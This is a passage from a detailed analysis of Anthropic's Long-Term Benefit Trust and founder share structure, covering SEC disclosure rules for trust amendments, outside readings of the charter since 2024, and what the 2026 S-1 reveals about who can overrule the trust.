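| 8-K Item 5.03: charter and bylaws | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Proxy or information statement | Does not apply, as stockholders take no action | Does not apply |
| 8-K Item 1.01: material agreements | Clearly applies if Ostler is a party with material rights or duties and the change is material; otherwise doubtful | Does not apply |
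| 8-K Item 3.03: rights of registered stock | Arguably applies, but weakly | Does not apply |
| 8-K Item 5.01: change in control | Does not apply, as the same trustees still choose most directors | Arguably applies |
| Item 601: material contracts | Applies on much the same conditions as Item 1.01 | Does not apply, unless Ostler has a beneficial interest |
| Item 601: voting trusts | Arguably applies, in the annual report only | Does not apply |
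| Item 601: amendments to earlier exhibits | Arguably applies; depends on whether Ostler had to file the original | Does not apply if Ostler filed the original voluntarily or never filed it |
| Schedule 13D | Does not apply to the unlisted special share | Arguably applies if the founders hold over 5% of the listed stock |

Item 1.01 is the item most likely to require a prompt announcement about the trust. The form defines a material agreement as one that creates material obligations enforceable against the company, or material rights that the company can enforce against another party. An agreement that binds only the trustees might fall outside this definition. Morley and colleagues wrote that Anthropic could enforce its trust agreement. If that is still true, Anthropic would find it hard to argue that the agreement falls outside the definition.

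Ostler might then claim that the change was immaterial, since the trustees still elect the same number of directors and the company's finances are unaffected. Investors could reply that the deleted instruction determined what sort of directors the trustees would elect, and they probably have the better argument, especially if Ostler used the trust to explain itself to them. Anthropic described its trust on the cover of its S-1, so it would be awkward for the company to treat a major change to the trust as unimportant a few months later.

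The argument under Item 3.03 is weaker because the holders of listed stock have the same votes as before. It would be stronger if the amendment changed one of their own powers. In the early version of Anthropic's trust, for example, a supermajority of stockholders could override the trustees. Raising the required percentage would have weakened their right to override, although that right came from a trust agreement and not from their shares. The SEC staff's advice on confidential voting supports a broad reading, but it concerned exhibits, not 8-Ks. Even if Item 3.03 applies, the filing period may start late. When a company adopted a plan to give its shareholders new purchase rights, SEC staff counted from the day the company issued the rights, not from the board's earlier decision.

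A mission trust is probably not a voting trust in the ordinary sense. Ostler issued the special share directly to the trust, and no stockholder gave up shares for a trustee to vote. If the SEC disagreed, little would change. Item 601 requires companies to file voting trust agreements with annual reports but not with quarterly ones, so outsiders might wait more than a year to read an amendment signed in January.

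The rule on amended exhibits requires companies to file changes to documents they have filed before, but it has two gaps. It refers to exhibits to annual and quarterly reports and to Form 10, another registration form, and does not mention the S-1. It also exempts the company if the original exhibit "would not be currently required". A company that publishes its trust agreement voluntarily can therefore argue that it has no duty to publish the amendments.

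Anthropic's exhibit numbering leaves it room to make this argument. According to Rijo, it numbered its trust and founder agreements 99.1 and 99.2. Item 601 uses 99 for additional exhibits that a company wishes to file, and has other numbers for voting trusts and material contracts. The numbering is only weak evidence of Anthropic's legal view, and would not bind the SEC. The same filing lists several financing agreements under number 4, the category for security holders' rights, but cites the redaction rule for material contracts. The exhibit list in Anthropic's first annual report will be a better indication. That report is due by the end of March 2027 if Anthropic's financial year ends in December. If the list includes the trust agreement, the first gap closes, but the second remains.

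Outsiders are less likely to learn of the change to the founders' LLC, because most of the rules concern the company's own agreements and Ostler has not signed the LLC's. Item 5.01, which covers changes in control, might apply because the SEC defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, by votes, contract or other means. Ostler could respond that the LLC lacks that power because it elects only two of Ostler's five directors. Anthropic, by contrast, calls itself a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that normally depends on one person or group holding more than half the votes for directors. If one founder took over the Founder LLC's vote, Anthropic might struggle to argue that control had not changed.

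Schedule 13D is unlikely to require a founders' LLC to publish changes to its governing agreement. The schedule covers listed voting stock, and the share that gives the LLC most of its votes may be unlisted, as Anthropic's Class F share is. The founders' ordinary shares could count, but the founders can probably use Schedule 13G for those they held before the listing. The LLC could therefore change who casts a majority of the general votes without anyone having to publish the amended agreement.

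### Who can act on a missed filing

The SEC can bring a case over a late or missing report without proving that the company meant to hide anything. Some failures also carry an automatic penalty. WilmerHale lists Items 3.03, 5.01 and 5.03 among those where a company that misses a filing can lose the use of Form S-3, a short registration form that speeds up the sale of new shares. A newly listed company must already wait a year to use the form, and a missed report during that year could extend the wait.

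A missed report under Item 1.01 has no such effect. The SEC also gives companies a limited safe harbour from its main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, if their only fault was failing to file under that item. The safe harbour lasts until the next quarterly or annual report is due. The item most likely to cover a change to a trust agreement therefore carries some of the lightest consequences for a missed report.

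Investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 if they bought or sold shares and lost money because of a misleading statement. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission, even of something the company had a duty to disclose, supports such a claim only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Investors therefore have a weak case if Ostler's next annual report does not mention the trustees' instructions, but a strong one if it repeats that the trustees must put safety first, provided that they lost money. They may not have lost any, since dropping a costly safeguard could raise the share price.

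Delaware law gives stockholders of a PBC another claim, for breach of the balancing duty. To bring it, they normally need to own 2% of the company's shares, but in a listed company they need only 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For a company worth $100 billion, listing lowers the threshold from $2 billion to $2 million. The claim concerns the directors' decisions, not the company's filings. Under the Delaware Code, directors satisfy the duty if a decision is informed, disinterested, and one that some person of sound judgment would approve.

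People who own no shares can't bring any of these claims. They can send the SEC a tip, but first they have to learn that the amendment exists. Trustees, directors and employees are much more likely to know, and the SEC pays them a reward if they provide original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

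## What outsiders could learn about Anthropic's trust before October 2026

Until its listing, Anthropic had to disclose almost nothing about its trust except the charter provisions on Class T stock. Outsiders, mostly bloggers and forum commenters, spent more than two years trying to work out the rest, starting from two descriptions that the company and its lawyers had published in autumn 2023.

### The 2023 descriptions

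Anthropic created the Class T stock in May 2023, at the close of its Series C funding round, and explained it publicly that September. The trust's power to choose directors would grow over time and as the company raised money, and Anthropic promised that it would extend to a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, including Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

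Anthropic admitted that the design had conflicting aims. It wanted the trust to be hard to undo, but it also called the arrangement an experiment and thought such things were rarely right at the first attempt. It expected most changes to have the consent of the trustees and either the board or the stockholders, except when the stockholders used their override.

Morley and colleagues' October account added that trustees and directors could no longer agree on changes by themselves once the trust could elect most of the board. The limit is sensible, since trustees could otherwise rewrite their own instructions with the help of directors they had chosen. It also meant that every important change after that would need a stockholder vote. Neither description specified how large the vote had to be, with or without the trustees' consent, or which stockholders could vote.

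### The argument that the trust might be powerless

On 27 May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, published *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. His sources were the two descriptions and an article in the news outlet Vox. He argued, more cautiously than the title suggests, that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked, and he gave four reasons for doubt.

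Anthropic and certain long-standing stockholders had the right to enforce the trust agreement. Stein-Perlman did not know what this meant, and later wrote that it sounded like an easy way to subvert the trust. Campbell Hutcheson, a commenter, replied that a purpose trust needs such enforcers because it has no beneficiaries, but he left open whether the power to enforce the trust included a power to dissolve it. Another commenter guessed that the minimum holding period for stockholders was meant to deter corporate raiders. Someone independent of Anthropic also told Stein-Perlman that the power was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He accepted this but remained a little suspicious.

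The override was a more serious worry. Stein-Perlman argued that nobody could assess it without knowing the percentage required, and that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might be able to reach it together. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, addressed part of this within days in an interview with TIME. According to passages Stein-Perlman copied into the comments on his post, Israel said that neither company held voting shares, so neither could contribute to a supermajority. That ruled out the two most obvious candidates, but outsiders still didn't know who held the votes.

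Stein-Perlman also pointed out that the trust agreement might contain other weaknesses that no one had thought to ask about, and no one could check this without the text.

Stein-Perlman's remaining doubt was about a late appointment. Vox had reported that the trust would elect a fifth director in the autumn of 2023, but by late May 2024 Anthropic had not said whether this had happened, or who sat on the board or the trust. Within days of his post, the company announced that the trust had appointed Jay Kreps. Some commenters suspected that the criticism had prompted the announcement, but Stein-Perlman thought the timing was probably a coincidence. The trust's membership remained hard to follow. Stein-Perlman inferred from the TIME article that four of the five original trustees were still in place, then corrected himself when he learned that Matheny had left about five months earlier, in December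 2023. Christiano had left in April 2024. Stein-Perlman regarded the two as the trust's AI safety experts.

Stein-Perlman concluded that the override might restrain the trustees even if stockholders never used it, because trustees who expect to lose their powers may avoid provoking the stockholders. He also took Anthropic's silence as a sign that the terms were weak, since the company could have settled the matter by publishing a percentage and he could think of no other reason to withhold it. Zachary Brown replied that the terms might be strong, and that Anthropic might not want investors and staff to think it vulnerable to a crisis like the one OpenAI had just been through. Stein-Perlman doubted this, because Anthropic's chief executive had spoken openly of investors who feared "this body of random people". Brown himself expected the major investors to know the terms already. On balance,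 Anthropic's silence was weak evidence either way.

A commenter called Cullen thought it a huge overstatement to call the trust "powerless". He would use the word only if investors could trivially stop the trust from overriding their financial interests, for instance by a simple majority, and he put the chance of that below 5%. Another commenter, Larks, pointed to OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. Larks considered that board effectively powerless, whatever its formal rights. Cullen replied that the dismissal might have succeeded in slightly different circumstances, and noted that the odds of Altman's quick return on prediction markets had been well below half for long periods. Larks objected that the odds reflected traders' uncertainty, and that the board might have been bound to fail all along. The trust agreement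 would have shown whether a simple majority of investors could stop the trust, but it would not have settled the disagreement about OpenAI's board.

Stein-Perlman wanted Anthropic to publish the rules for changing the trust, promise to announce any changes, and name the trust's members. He later suggested, as a fallback, that the company could let an outsider he trusted read the agreement in confidence and report any big concerns. He did not argue that the trust should have as much power as possible.

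### The thresholds in the charter

Two weeks after his first post, Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter and its earlier versions from the state of Delaware. He published his reading of them on AI Lab Watch on 12 June 2024. The charter's most useful passage defined a "Transfer Approval Threshold", which stockholders could meet by winning either separate votes within three groups of stock or a single vote of all stockholders together. Two of the groups consisted of preferred stock, the kind that investors in funding rounds usually receive.

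| Way to meet the threshold | Until one year after the "Final Phase-In Date" | From then on |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes (all three needed) | A majority of the founders' voting common stock; a majority of the Series A preferred stock; a majority of the votes of other voting preferred stock | At least 75% of the founders' voting common stock; at least 50% of the Series A preferred stock; at least 75% of the votes of other voting preferred stock |
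| Combined vote | At least 75% of all general votes | At least 85% of all general votes |

The combined vote excluded the trust's own Class T stock and all non-voting preferred stock. The requirement for the Series A stock became very slightly easier to meet in the later period, because exactly half would then be enough. That may have been a drafting error.

The higher thresholds applied from November 2025, one year after the Final Phase-In Date. According to a comment on AI Lab Watch's post that quotes the charter, that date was the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. The fundraising condition was met first, so the Final Phase-In Date fell in November 2024, when the trust also gained the right to elect three of the five directors. This suggests that the board made its determination around March 2024. Outsiders could not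 have worked out the date from the charter alone, because the board made the determination internally. They knew when to expect the trust's majority because TIME had reported it.

The scope of the thresholds is harder to establish. They applied to the Class T stock, including its conversion into ordinary shares. Stein-Perlman also read the charter as requiring the same threshold, plus the votes of 75% of the directors, for any amendment to the provisions on the trust. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so at least two of the trust's three would have had to agree. Other clauses seemed to go further, keeping the Class T stock in existence until the trust chose to convert it and forbidding Anthropic to take away its powers in the meantime. Stein-Perlman wrote that this reading "seems crazy" and suspected that he had misunderstood. If this reading was right, stockholders could not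 remove the trust through the charter without its consent, and the 85% threshold was an additional requirement.

The charter protected only the Class T stock, and the trust agreement governed the trustees who held it. If the agreement let some majority of stockholders replace the trustees, those stockholders could install trustees willing to give up the stock, and the trust would then give the consent that the charter required. Stein-Perlman wrote that the charter gave the trust a great deal of protection from charter amendments, "but not necessarily from Trust Agreement shenanigans".

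Morley and colleagues had described a "single, harmonized set of processes" for amending the charter and the trust agreement, which was one good reason to think that both used the same percentages. But Anthropic had described the override as stockholders acting alone, while a charter amendment also needed the consent of 75% of the board. Stein-Perlman considered the description "odd and misleading" if it referred to the charter, and suggested that it might refer to the trust agreement instead. The figures of 75% and 85% were therefore a reasonable guess about the override, but outsiders could not confirm them.

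The charter also required Anthropic to warn the trust five days before selling or transferring stock with at least half of the total voting power. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a limit of 2%, though he said he did not know how burdensome that would be. A series of smaller sales could have avoided triggering the warning and still changed who could meet the thresholds.

### The same thresholds with different shareholdings

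Even a stockholder vote with known percentages is hard to interpret if nobody knows who holds the shares. The table applies the thresholds in force from November 2025 to three invented companies, each with 100 shares that carry one vote each.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 40 | 12 | 20 |
| Series A investors | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Later investors with votes | 40 | 60 | 16 |
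| Employees and others | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Fewest votes that can win the three separate votes | 65 | 58 | 29 |
| Can the others meet the threshold if every founder refuses? | No, they have only 60 | Yes, they have 88 | No, they have only 80 |

Company A is closest to what most people would imagine an 85% rule to be. The founders can block any change, and they need broad support from investors to make one. In Company B, the investors and employees together hold more than 85 votes, so they can meet the threshold even if every founder objects. In Company C, 29 votes are enough: 15 from the founders, two from Series A investors and 12 from later investors. The employees hold most of the votes, but they have no part in the separate votes.

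Company A could become something like Company B by issuing new shares, without changing its charter. This was a practical concern because Anthropic held several large funding rounds in these years.

Stein-Perlman tried to work out how the votes were actually divided and gave up. Some Series C shares carried votes and others did not, and he couldn't tell which investors had which. The charter listed how many shares of each class the company could issue, but not who owned them. He was still reassured, and tentatively called the threshold "super reasonable". The separate Series A vote may comfort people who care about safety, because early backers included Jaan Tallinn, an investor known for funding work on AI risk. But the charter did not show how much of that stock he owned, or whether he had kept it.

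Another reader of the charter commented that they could not see how stockholders would call a vote to undo the Class T stock once the trust controlled the board, and guessed that the answer was in the private bylaws. The commenter also asked whether the trustees had a duty to make sure that the company was profitable. Morley and colleagues had written that trustees must ensure that Anthropic "combines its pursuit of profit" with its mission, which an outsider could read as either a duty or a loose description.

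### Later readings of the charter

A clause added to Anthropic's charter after the September 2023 version could require the preferred stockholders' director or 61% of the board to approve certain decisions. According to loops, these were "listed in a secret agreement", the Investors' Rights Agreement. The trust's majority fell just short of 61%, at three directors out of five (60%) or four out of seven (57%), and the drafters may have chosen the figure for that reason. The trust's directors would have needed one more vote for anything on the list, and outsiders could not know whether it included dismissing the chief executive. The clause was gone by the charter of September 2026, although loops thought that the private agreement probably still gave the preferred stockholders' director some powers.

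In 2026 outsiders disagreed about which directors the trust had chosen. In April Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan's appointment had given trust-appointed directors a majority. That meant four of the seven directors, but outsiders could be certain of only three. The fourth could have been Chris Liddell, whose appointment in February had come without any mention of the trust. Commenters on Stein-Perlman's first post thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei. Stein-Perlman believed that the trust had gained control of her seat in November 2024 and had left her in it. Either director would bring the count to four, but if it was Amodei, the trust's majority would have depended on the company's president, who is also the chief executive's sister. In October, loops favored the Liddell explanation and listed Amodei as a director elected by common stockholders.

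Outsiders also could not tell how many trustees there were supposed to be. After Kreps left the board in May 2026, a commenter counted only three trustees, down from five, and wondered whether a supermajority of investors had reduced the size of the trust. Unfilled vacancies were a likelier cause, but the commenter could not rule out a reduction because no public document gave the required number of trustees or the rules for changing it. On 21 October, Kahn (2026) reported a new appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

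Some academics regarded the investors' override as the best feature of the design. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, described a paper by the law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter about companies that give "mission guardians" power over investors. Their cautionary example was the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors decided in 2021 to stop the sale of its products through an Israeli licensee. The parent company, Unilever, suffered boycotts and lost billions in market value, then gave the licensee permanent rights, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Fried thought Anthropic's trust was more workable because a supermajority of investors could end it and remove the directors it had appointed. He expected that trustees who knew this would back off before they went too far.

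Fried and Stein-Perlman thus expected the override to affect the trustees in much the same way, but this worried one of them and reassured the other. Fried also described investors as able to remove sitting directors. The 2023 texts mentioned changes to the trust and its powers but not the removal of sitting directors, and neither they nor the charter settled whether investors had that right.

Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing on 1 June 2026, and more of its plans reached the public through leaks. In August, Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the company was preparing stock with extra votes for its founders. The next month, Reuters saw a copy of the filing and reported that the founders' planned share of the vote was 50.1%. Ya Libnan also ran the report, as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab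 via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). That share would let the founders block any override that needed 85%, provided that the wording of the trust agreement allowed their new votes to count towards it.

On 7 October, loops published the last detailed reading of the charter before the listing. The charter contains no stockholder override, which supports the interpretation that Stein-Perlman had found too strange to believe in 2024. The override that Anthropic and its lawyers had described was therefore presumably in the trust agreement. Both that agreement and the Voting Agreement were still private.

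The Wall Street Journal covered the trust again on 22 October, after Anthropic had begun presenting itself to stock market investors. In the version published by Bilanz, the Journal wrote that the trust could block important company decisions. People who had read the charter had found no power stronger than a right to advance notice. The Journal may have meant the trust's indirect influence through its directors, or the trust may have had a veto in a document that outsiders hadn't seen.

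### Questions still open on 25 October 2026

The next day Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its S-1, which, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, created five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale. On the eve of the filing, the public still could not answer these questions:

1. What majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent? The charter's 85% was the best available guess.
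2. Could stockholders end the trust and remove its directors, or only amend its terms?
3. Which shares counted towards the override, who owned them, and would the founders' new votes be included?
4. Could the trustees and the board still make any changes without stockholders, and who decided whether a change was important enough to need a stockholder vote?
5. How much stock did a group need to enforce the trust agreement, how long must it have held the stock, and what could it ask a court to do?
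6. Had the trust promised, in the Voting Agreement, to choose directors in a particular way?
7. Which board decisions could the investors' director hold up under the Investors' Rights Agreement?
8. Could the trust itself block any company decision, or could it act only through its directors?
9. How many trustees did the agreement require, and could anyone other than the trustees remove one?
10. Had anyone amended the trust agreement since 2023, and would Anthropic have had to tell the public?

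## What Anthropic's published trust and founder agreements show

Anthropic's S-1 came with 33 exhibits, most of them about chips, loans, leases and pay. Only a few contain the mission lock. Rijo lists these as five charter and bylaw documents (Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5), a stockholders' agreement among the material contracts (Exhibits 10.1 to 10.14), and the trust and founder agreements (Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2).

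A company about to go public often files both its current charter and the one that will replace it. Zinner cites Exhibit 3.1 to an amended S-1 for the private company's charter. The Class F share comes from the new charter, so someone who read only Exhibit 3.1 could conclude that the founders had no special vote.

Journalists and bloggers who read the filing have mostly described how directors are chosen and how much weight the founders' share carries. They have paid less attention to the clauses on amending, ending and enforcing the trust, which they have tended to summarise rather than quote. Their accounts are therefore more reliable on the general effect of these clauses than on the exact conditions.

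Zinner's account of the final prospectus dates from 21 November, two days after trading began. If Anthropic has amended its charter since then, a Form 8-K should contain the new text. The trust and founder agreements might be amended without one, so the absence of a filing would not prove that they are unchanged.

### How the trust elects most of the board

The trust's single Class T share lets it fill four of the board's seven seats. According to Zinner, the trust has had this right since February, so the listing did not increase the proportion of seats it can fill.

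The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant at the time of the final prospectus. Sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, so with four in office, three must agree. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. They must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before making an appointment. Zinner describes this as a requirement to give notice, not to get consent, which would mean the committee could argue against a candidate but not refuse one.

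The trustees can also use the Class T share to remove a director they have lost confidence in. Directors owe their duties to the company, so the trust's four directors do not have to follow the trustees' instructions. The trust cannot vote on other stockholder matters.

The Nominating and Governance Committee must consent to the trust's nominee for one of the four seats. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies". In *Who controls powerful AI?*, published by KSL, Reuters reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. Reuters attributes the controlled status to the trust's power over the board, not to the founders' votes. The trust's power thus qualifies Anthropic for the exemption that lets a founder help decide whether the trust can fill its fourth seat. Reuters' explanation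 also slightly weakens the argument that a change inside the founders' LLC would be a change in control of Anthropic.

If the committee kept refusing nominees, the board would have three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by the general vote. The chief executive could break ties before the listing, and if the new charter keeps that rule, the founders' side would usually win. The trust's directors could try to avoid this by changing the committee's membership while they still had four votes, because a board normally appoints its own committees. But the bylaws or the stockholders' agreement might fix who sits on the committee, so those are the first documents to check when assessing how secure the trust's majority is.

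Popular AI found that Anthropic's S-1 also explicitly denies the trust and its trustees authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees objected to the release of a new model, they could advise against it and try to persuade the directors. As a last resort, they could replace the directors they had chosen, but Anthropic might already have released the model by then.

### How the founders' share works

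The Founder LLC's single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote because its number of votes grows as Anthropic issues more stock. If holders of Class A stock, the ordinary shares that the public can buy, have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the Class F share gains slightly more than a billion votes. Anthropic therefore can't dilute the founders' vote by issuing new shares, as a company often can with a large stockholder.

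The Founder LLC alone can therefore use its Class F share to fill the three board seats outside the trust's control. Together, the trust and the LLC can elect the whole board. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned in the S-1 that Class A holders generally could not affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

Inside the LLC, each decision on how to vote the share needs a majority of the founders, which means four people while all seven remain. A tie is impossible if all seven vote yes or no, but could happen with six. In a deadlock, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and the proposal wins 60% of the total. A deadlock among the founders therefore gives the public stockholders, for that one vote, the power they would have at an ordinary company.

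A founder can leave the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to the Reuters report that Ya Libnan republished. Lichtenberg notes that a founder can keep a say in the vote after giving away 98% of their stock. The founders own about 240 million shares each, so the remaining 2% would be 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million at the offer price of $83. If all seven founders did this, they would together own roughly 0.2% of the company and still control most of the general vote.

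The share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. If the LLC shrinks to exactly three members, two people can direct a majority of the general vote for as long as the third stays. Reuters, working from an earlier draft of the filing, wrote that the share starts to lapse when two or fewer "co-founders or their successors" remain. If founders can name successors who count towards the minimum of three, the share could outlast all seven founders. Readers can check the founder agreement and the charter for what makes someone a successor.

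After the share is gone, Class A holders will elect the three seats themselves, but the board will be divided into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms. Companies once commonly used staggered boards like this to prevent hostile takeovers, since a buyer would need at least two annual meetings to replace most of the directors. A buyer of Anthropic's ordinary shares could not replace most of the directors anyway while the trust elected four of the seven, so the staggering mostly helps if the trust has also lost its power. It could also hinder the trust, because under Delaware law stockholders can normally remove directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. Anthropic's charter would need an exception for the trust to keep removing its directors freely.

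### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

The founders elect a minority of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they "will largely run Anthropic indefinitely". One of his reasons is that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The employees' part of this power comes from Class E stock. Shortly before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described plans for employee stock that would carry tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. In the S-1, Anthropic said Class E stock carries votes only on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI calls "specified protections". These descriptions are consistent if the employees settle disagreements between the founders and the trust, which is probably what Anthropic intended.

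The founders cannot hold Class E stock, so overruling the trust requires both the founders and the employees who hold that stock to agree. But the founders set employees' pay and decide on their promotions, so employees may hesitate to vote against them unless the ballot is secret. According to Rijo, an employee who joins a rival loses the stock. This keeps competitors out of the vote, but it also excludes staff who leave for another AI company because they think Anthropic has become careless.

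OpenAI's crisis in 2023 suggests how such a vote might go. Nearly all of its employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman resigned, and they got most of what they wanted even though they had no formal vote. Anthropic's employees would have one, so they would not need to threaten anyone. But Anthropic recruits many people who care about AI safety, and they might not side with the founders if the trust had acted over a safety problem.

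The following example uses invented terms. Suppose that overruling the trust requires the consent of the Class F share and two-thirds of the Class E votes, and that 6,000 employees have one Class E vote each. The trust's directors have dismissed the chief executive, and the founders want to reverse the dismissal.

| Group | In favour | Against | Needed to overrule the trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders in the LLC | 4 | 3 | 4 |
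| Employees with Class E stock | 4,100 | 1,900 | 4,000 |
| Trustees | 0 | 4 | None |
| Class A holders | No vote | No vote | None |

The founders succeed even though three of them, nearly a third of the staff and all the trustees are opposed. If another 101 employees had voted against, the trust would have won. If the rule required only a simple majority of employees, the founders could have lost more than a thousand of their supporters and still succeeded. Knowing that founders and employees can overrule the trust is therefore not enough to judge how easily they could do it.

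An outsider would also have to learn what "overrule" covers. Reversing one decision is much less drastic than rewriting the trust agreement or abolishing the Class T share, and the required votes may differ. The founders' deadlock rule works well in a general vote, where the Class F votes can divide 60 to 40. But if a rule requires the consent of the single Class F share, a split vote leaves it unclear whether that consent has been given. The outsider would also need to know what happens after the Class F share lapses, because the employees might then be able to overrule the trust on their own, or nobody might be able to.

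### Changing, ending and enforcing the trust

In 2023 Morley and colleagues presented the override as a protection for stockholders. If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can now overrule the trust are founders and employees. Many of them own ordinary shares and have the same financial interests as the investors, but a pension fund that buys Anthropic stock can't count on them to use the override on its behalf.

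Part of the mechanism has probably also moved from the private trust agreement, where loops had placed the override, to a public document. Delaware requires the voting rights of a class of stock to be in the charter or in a board resolution that the company files with the state. A change to the employees' Class E vote should therefore now produce a public filing, even if a change to the trust agreement does not.

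The stockholders' supermajority may still exist alongside the newer power. If it does, and Anthropic kept the 85% threshold from its old charter, the result of a vote would depend heavily on whether the Class F share counts. The next table assumes that the founders own 1.7 billion of 10 billion Class A shares. The total is a round number but probably not far off.

| Does the Class F share count? | Founders' position | Support needed from other Class A holders to reach 85% |
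|---|---|---|
| Yes | In favour | About 64% |
| Yes | Against | Impossible |
| No | In favour | About 82% |
| No | Against | Impossible, as they hold only 83% of the votes |

In the last case, the founders can block the change only because of their ordinary shares. They have pledged to give away 80% of these, which would leave them with about 3% of the Class A votes. The other holders could then reach 85% without them if the recipients voted independently. Some recipients may not, since the exhibits include proxies that let Dario Amodei vote two charities' shares. If the Class F share counts, the founders could still block an override after giving those shares away.

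The Class T share has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for the possibility that it disappears. It says this is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Reuters adds that even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T stock, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. That protection is much weaker than the trust, because it would leave only the balancing duty of a PBC's directors, and the new stockholder could choose most of them.

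Anthropic's request for flexibility is reasonable up to a point, because a trust that nobody could change might end up with trustees who were incompetent or who cared about something other than the mission. But flexibility also weakens the lock, so its value depends on who can use it. Investors had a financial reason to remove the trust. The founders have one too, although their pledges reduce it, and they are also the managers whom the trust's directors supervise.

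An outsider comparing the old and new charters should also check whether the trust kept its rights to advance notice after the listing, and whether it would get any warning before founders and employees voted to overrule it.

If the filed agreement keeps the enforcement rule described in 2023, with its minimum stake and holding period for stockholders, the listing changed who qualifies to sue the trustees. Investors who bought in the offering would have to wait out the holding period, however many shares they owned. Amazon and Google, whose stakes Zinner puts at 14.6% and 13.4%, might already qualify, because their Class N stock is equity even though it carries no general vote. Both are main suppliers to Anthropic, and they could be among the few outsiders able to sue.

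### The questions from before the filing

Ten questions were open on the eve of the filing, and some now have answers. Only the exact wording of the relevant texts, most of which are public, could settle the rest.

| Question before the filing | What the filing and accounts of it show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What majority could change the trust without the trustees' consent? | Founders and employees can overrule the trust together, according to Mowshowitz. The vote required of each group depends on the charter and Exhibit 99.1. | Partly answered |
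| 2. Could stockholders end the trust and remove its directors, or only amend its terms? | The filing provides for the Class T stock going away, as KSL reports. Removing sitting directors is a separate matter. | Partly answered |
| 3. Which shares counted, who owned them, and would the founders' new votes be included? | Class N has no general vote, and the largest holdings are public. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders take part in overruling the trust. Whether the Class F share counts towards a stockholder supermajority depends on the wording. | Partly answered |
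| 4. Could the trustees and the board make changes alone, and who decided whether a change was important? | The amendment clause of Exhibit 99.1 has to settle this. | Still open |
| 5. How much stock did a group need to enforce the agreement, for how long, and what could it ask a court to do? | The 2023 description gave no figures, and the enforcement clause has to supply them. | Still open |
| 6. Had the trust promised in the Voting Agreement to choose directors in a particular way? | The filing includes a stockholders' agreement. Rijo's list does not name the old Voting Agreement. | Still open for the years before the listing |
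| 7. Which decisions could the investors' director hold up? | No seat is now reserved for preferred stockholders. An investors' rights agreement is among the exhibits. | Answered for the future, open for the past |
| 8. Could the trust itself block company decisions? | It has no authority over management or strategy and works mainly through its directors, according to Popular AI. | Mostly answered |
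| 9. How many trustees were required, and could anyone else remove one? | There are five positions, and trustees appoint trustees, as Zinner reports. Removal depends on Exhibit 99.1. | Partly answered |
| 10. Had anyone amended the agreement since 2023, and would Anthropic have had to tell the public? | No law required a public announcement before the listing. The filed text may mention earlier versions, but it need not describe each change. | Partly answered |

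The answer to the seventh question relies on Reuters' account of the board. Class F and Class A holders elect Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a third director, who had not yet been named in September. Before the listing, preferred stockholders had their own seat, for which they chose Yasmin Razavi.

The same account supports loops in the dispute over which directors the trust had chosen. If Daniela Amodei holds one of the three general seats, she is not one of the trust's four directors, and Chris Liddell probably is. The account describes the board at the listing, not in April, when Anthropic first announced the trust's majority, but it would have been odd for the company to move its president from one kind of seat to the other in between.

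Other guesses were less accurate. The trust still has five positions and had left some empty, so the commenter who wondered whether investors had cut the number of trustees was wrong. The Wall Street Journal's report, in Bilanz, that the trust could block important decisions now looks mistaken, unless it referred to indirect influence. The presumption by loops that "some large majority" of stockholders could dissolve the trust may still be true, but it left out the founders and employees, who seem to have the easier route.

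The filing mattered most for the argument in Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He was right that others could overrule the trust, but he had worried mainly about large investors. In 2024, few people had suggested that Anthropic's own managers might share the power to override the trust, and the Class F and Class E stock did not yet exist.

### Reactions to the filing

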